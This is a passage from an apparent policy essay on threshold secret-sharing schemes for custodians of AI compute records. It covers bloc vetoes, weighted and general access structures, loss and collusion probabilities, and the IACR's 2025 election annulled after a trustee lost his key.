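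Giving some custodians more weight would not produce the same rule, which must accept two custodians from each bloc but reject three from one and one from the other. With equal weights, both groups have the same total, so no threshold can accept one and reject the other. Unequal weights don't remove this contradiction. Weights are better suited to giving one trusted institution a larger say, most simply by giving it several shares. The international body would need another 3.6 MB for each extra share of the segment keys.

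Blockchains, where weights can run into the thousands, need a more efficient scheme. *Verifiable Weighted Secret Sharing* (2025) aims for one that works when the parties cannot fully trust the dealer. Goel, Sasmal and Wang (2026), in *Weighted Cryptography with Weight-Independent Complexity*, extend their constructions to any rule that can be written as a compact combination of "and" and "or", including the two-bloc rule.

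*On Computational VSS for General Access Structures* (Atapoor, Baghery and colleagues, 2025) extends Π, the hash-based method, to a wide range of rules for who can recover the secret, so schemes using those rules can also be post-quantum. The framework requires that any two groups that are each unable to recover the secret leave out at least one custodian between them. A three-of-five rule meets this condition because two groups of two include at most four custodians. The two-bloc rule doesn't, because neither bloc can recover the secret alone and together they include every custodian.

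The condition rules out vetoes. If every custodian belongs to one of two blocs, the first bloc is unable to read the records alone exactly when the second can block recovery by staying away, whatever the scheme. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to bargain for a veto over changes to the rules on AI chips. That veto would preserve the existing rules, but a veto over records would let a state suppress the evidence against its own developers.

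The two-bloc rule also makes accidental loss more likely. If each of the six custodians has a 5% chance of losing its share, there is a 1.4% chance that at least one bloc drops below two shares. An ordinary threshold of four out of six would have a 0.2% chance of failing. That threshold would still require at least one custodian from each bloc, so either bloc could veto if all three of its members stayed away.

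With two custodians from each bloc, one neutral custodian and a threshold of three, neither bloc acting alone can read the records or block their recovery. But each bloc then has a strong reason to win over the neutral custodian, whose help would let it do both. With three neutral custodians and a threshold of four out of seven, a bloc would have to win over two neutral custodians. The original group of five could work the same way, as long as no government can direct more than two of its members.

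### An election that nobody could count

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) annulled its 2025 election because decryption needed all three trustees' keys and one trustee had lost his. Members had voted online from 17 October to 16 November, according to IACR's election page. In a notice of 21 November, IACR (2025) explained that requiring all three keys prevented any two trustees from working out the result or reading individual votes without the third.

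The new election began on the day of the notice, with the same candidates and electoral roll, and ran until 20 December. The trustee resigned, and the association appointed a replacement. It also changed the threshold to two out of three and promised a written procedure for trustees.

The new threshold gives up some secrecy to make recovery more likely. Suppose each trustee has a 5% chance of losing a key and, separately, a 5% chance of leaking it or colluding. When all three keys are necessary, the election fails 14% of the time, while the votes are exposed only 0.01% of the time. With two of three, each risk is 0.7%. The same calculation for five custodians gives:

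| Threshold | Chance that the secret is unrecoverable | Chance that colluders or thieves can read it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 5 of 5 | 23% | 0.00003% |

The lost key delayed IACR's election by about a month, because IACR could ask its members to vote again. Custodians of compute records could not ask a developer to repeat a training run from three years earlier, and a developer with something to hide would welcome the loss. This is a reason to avoid the higher thresholds for records, even though some developers would prefer them.

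A unanimous rule also makes it impossible to rebuild a lost share. If IACR had tested the trustees' keys during the voting, it would have found the loss sooner, but the other two trustees could not have rebuilt the missing share, because that takes as many trustees as recovering the secret.
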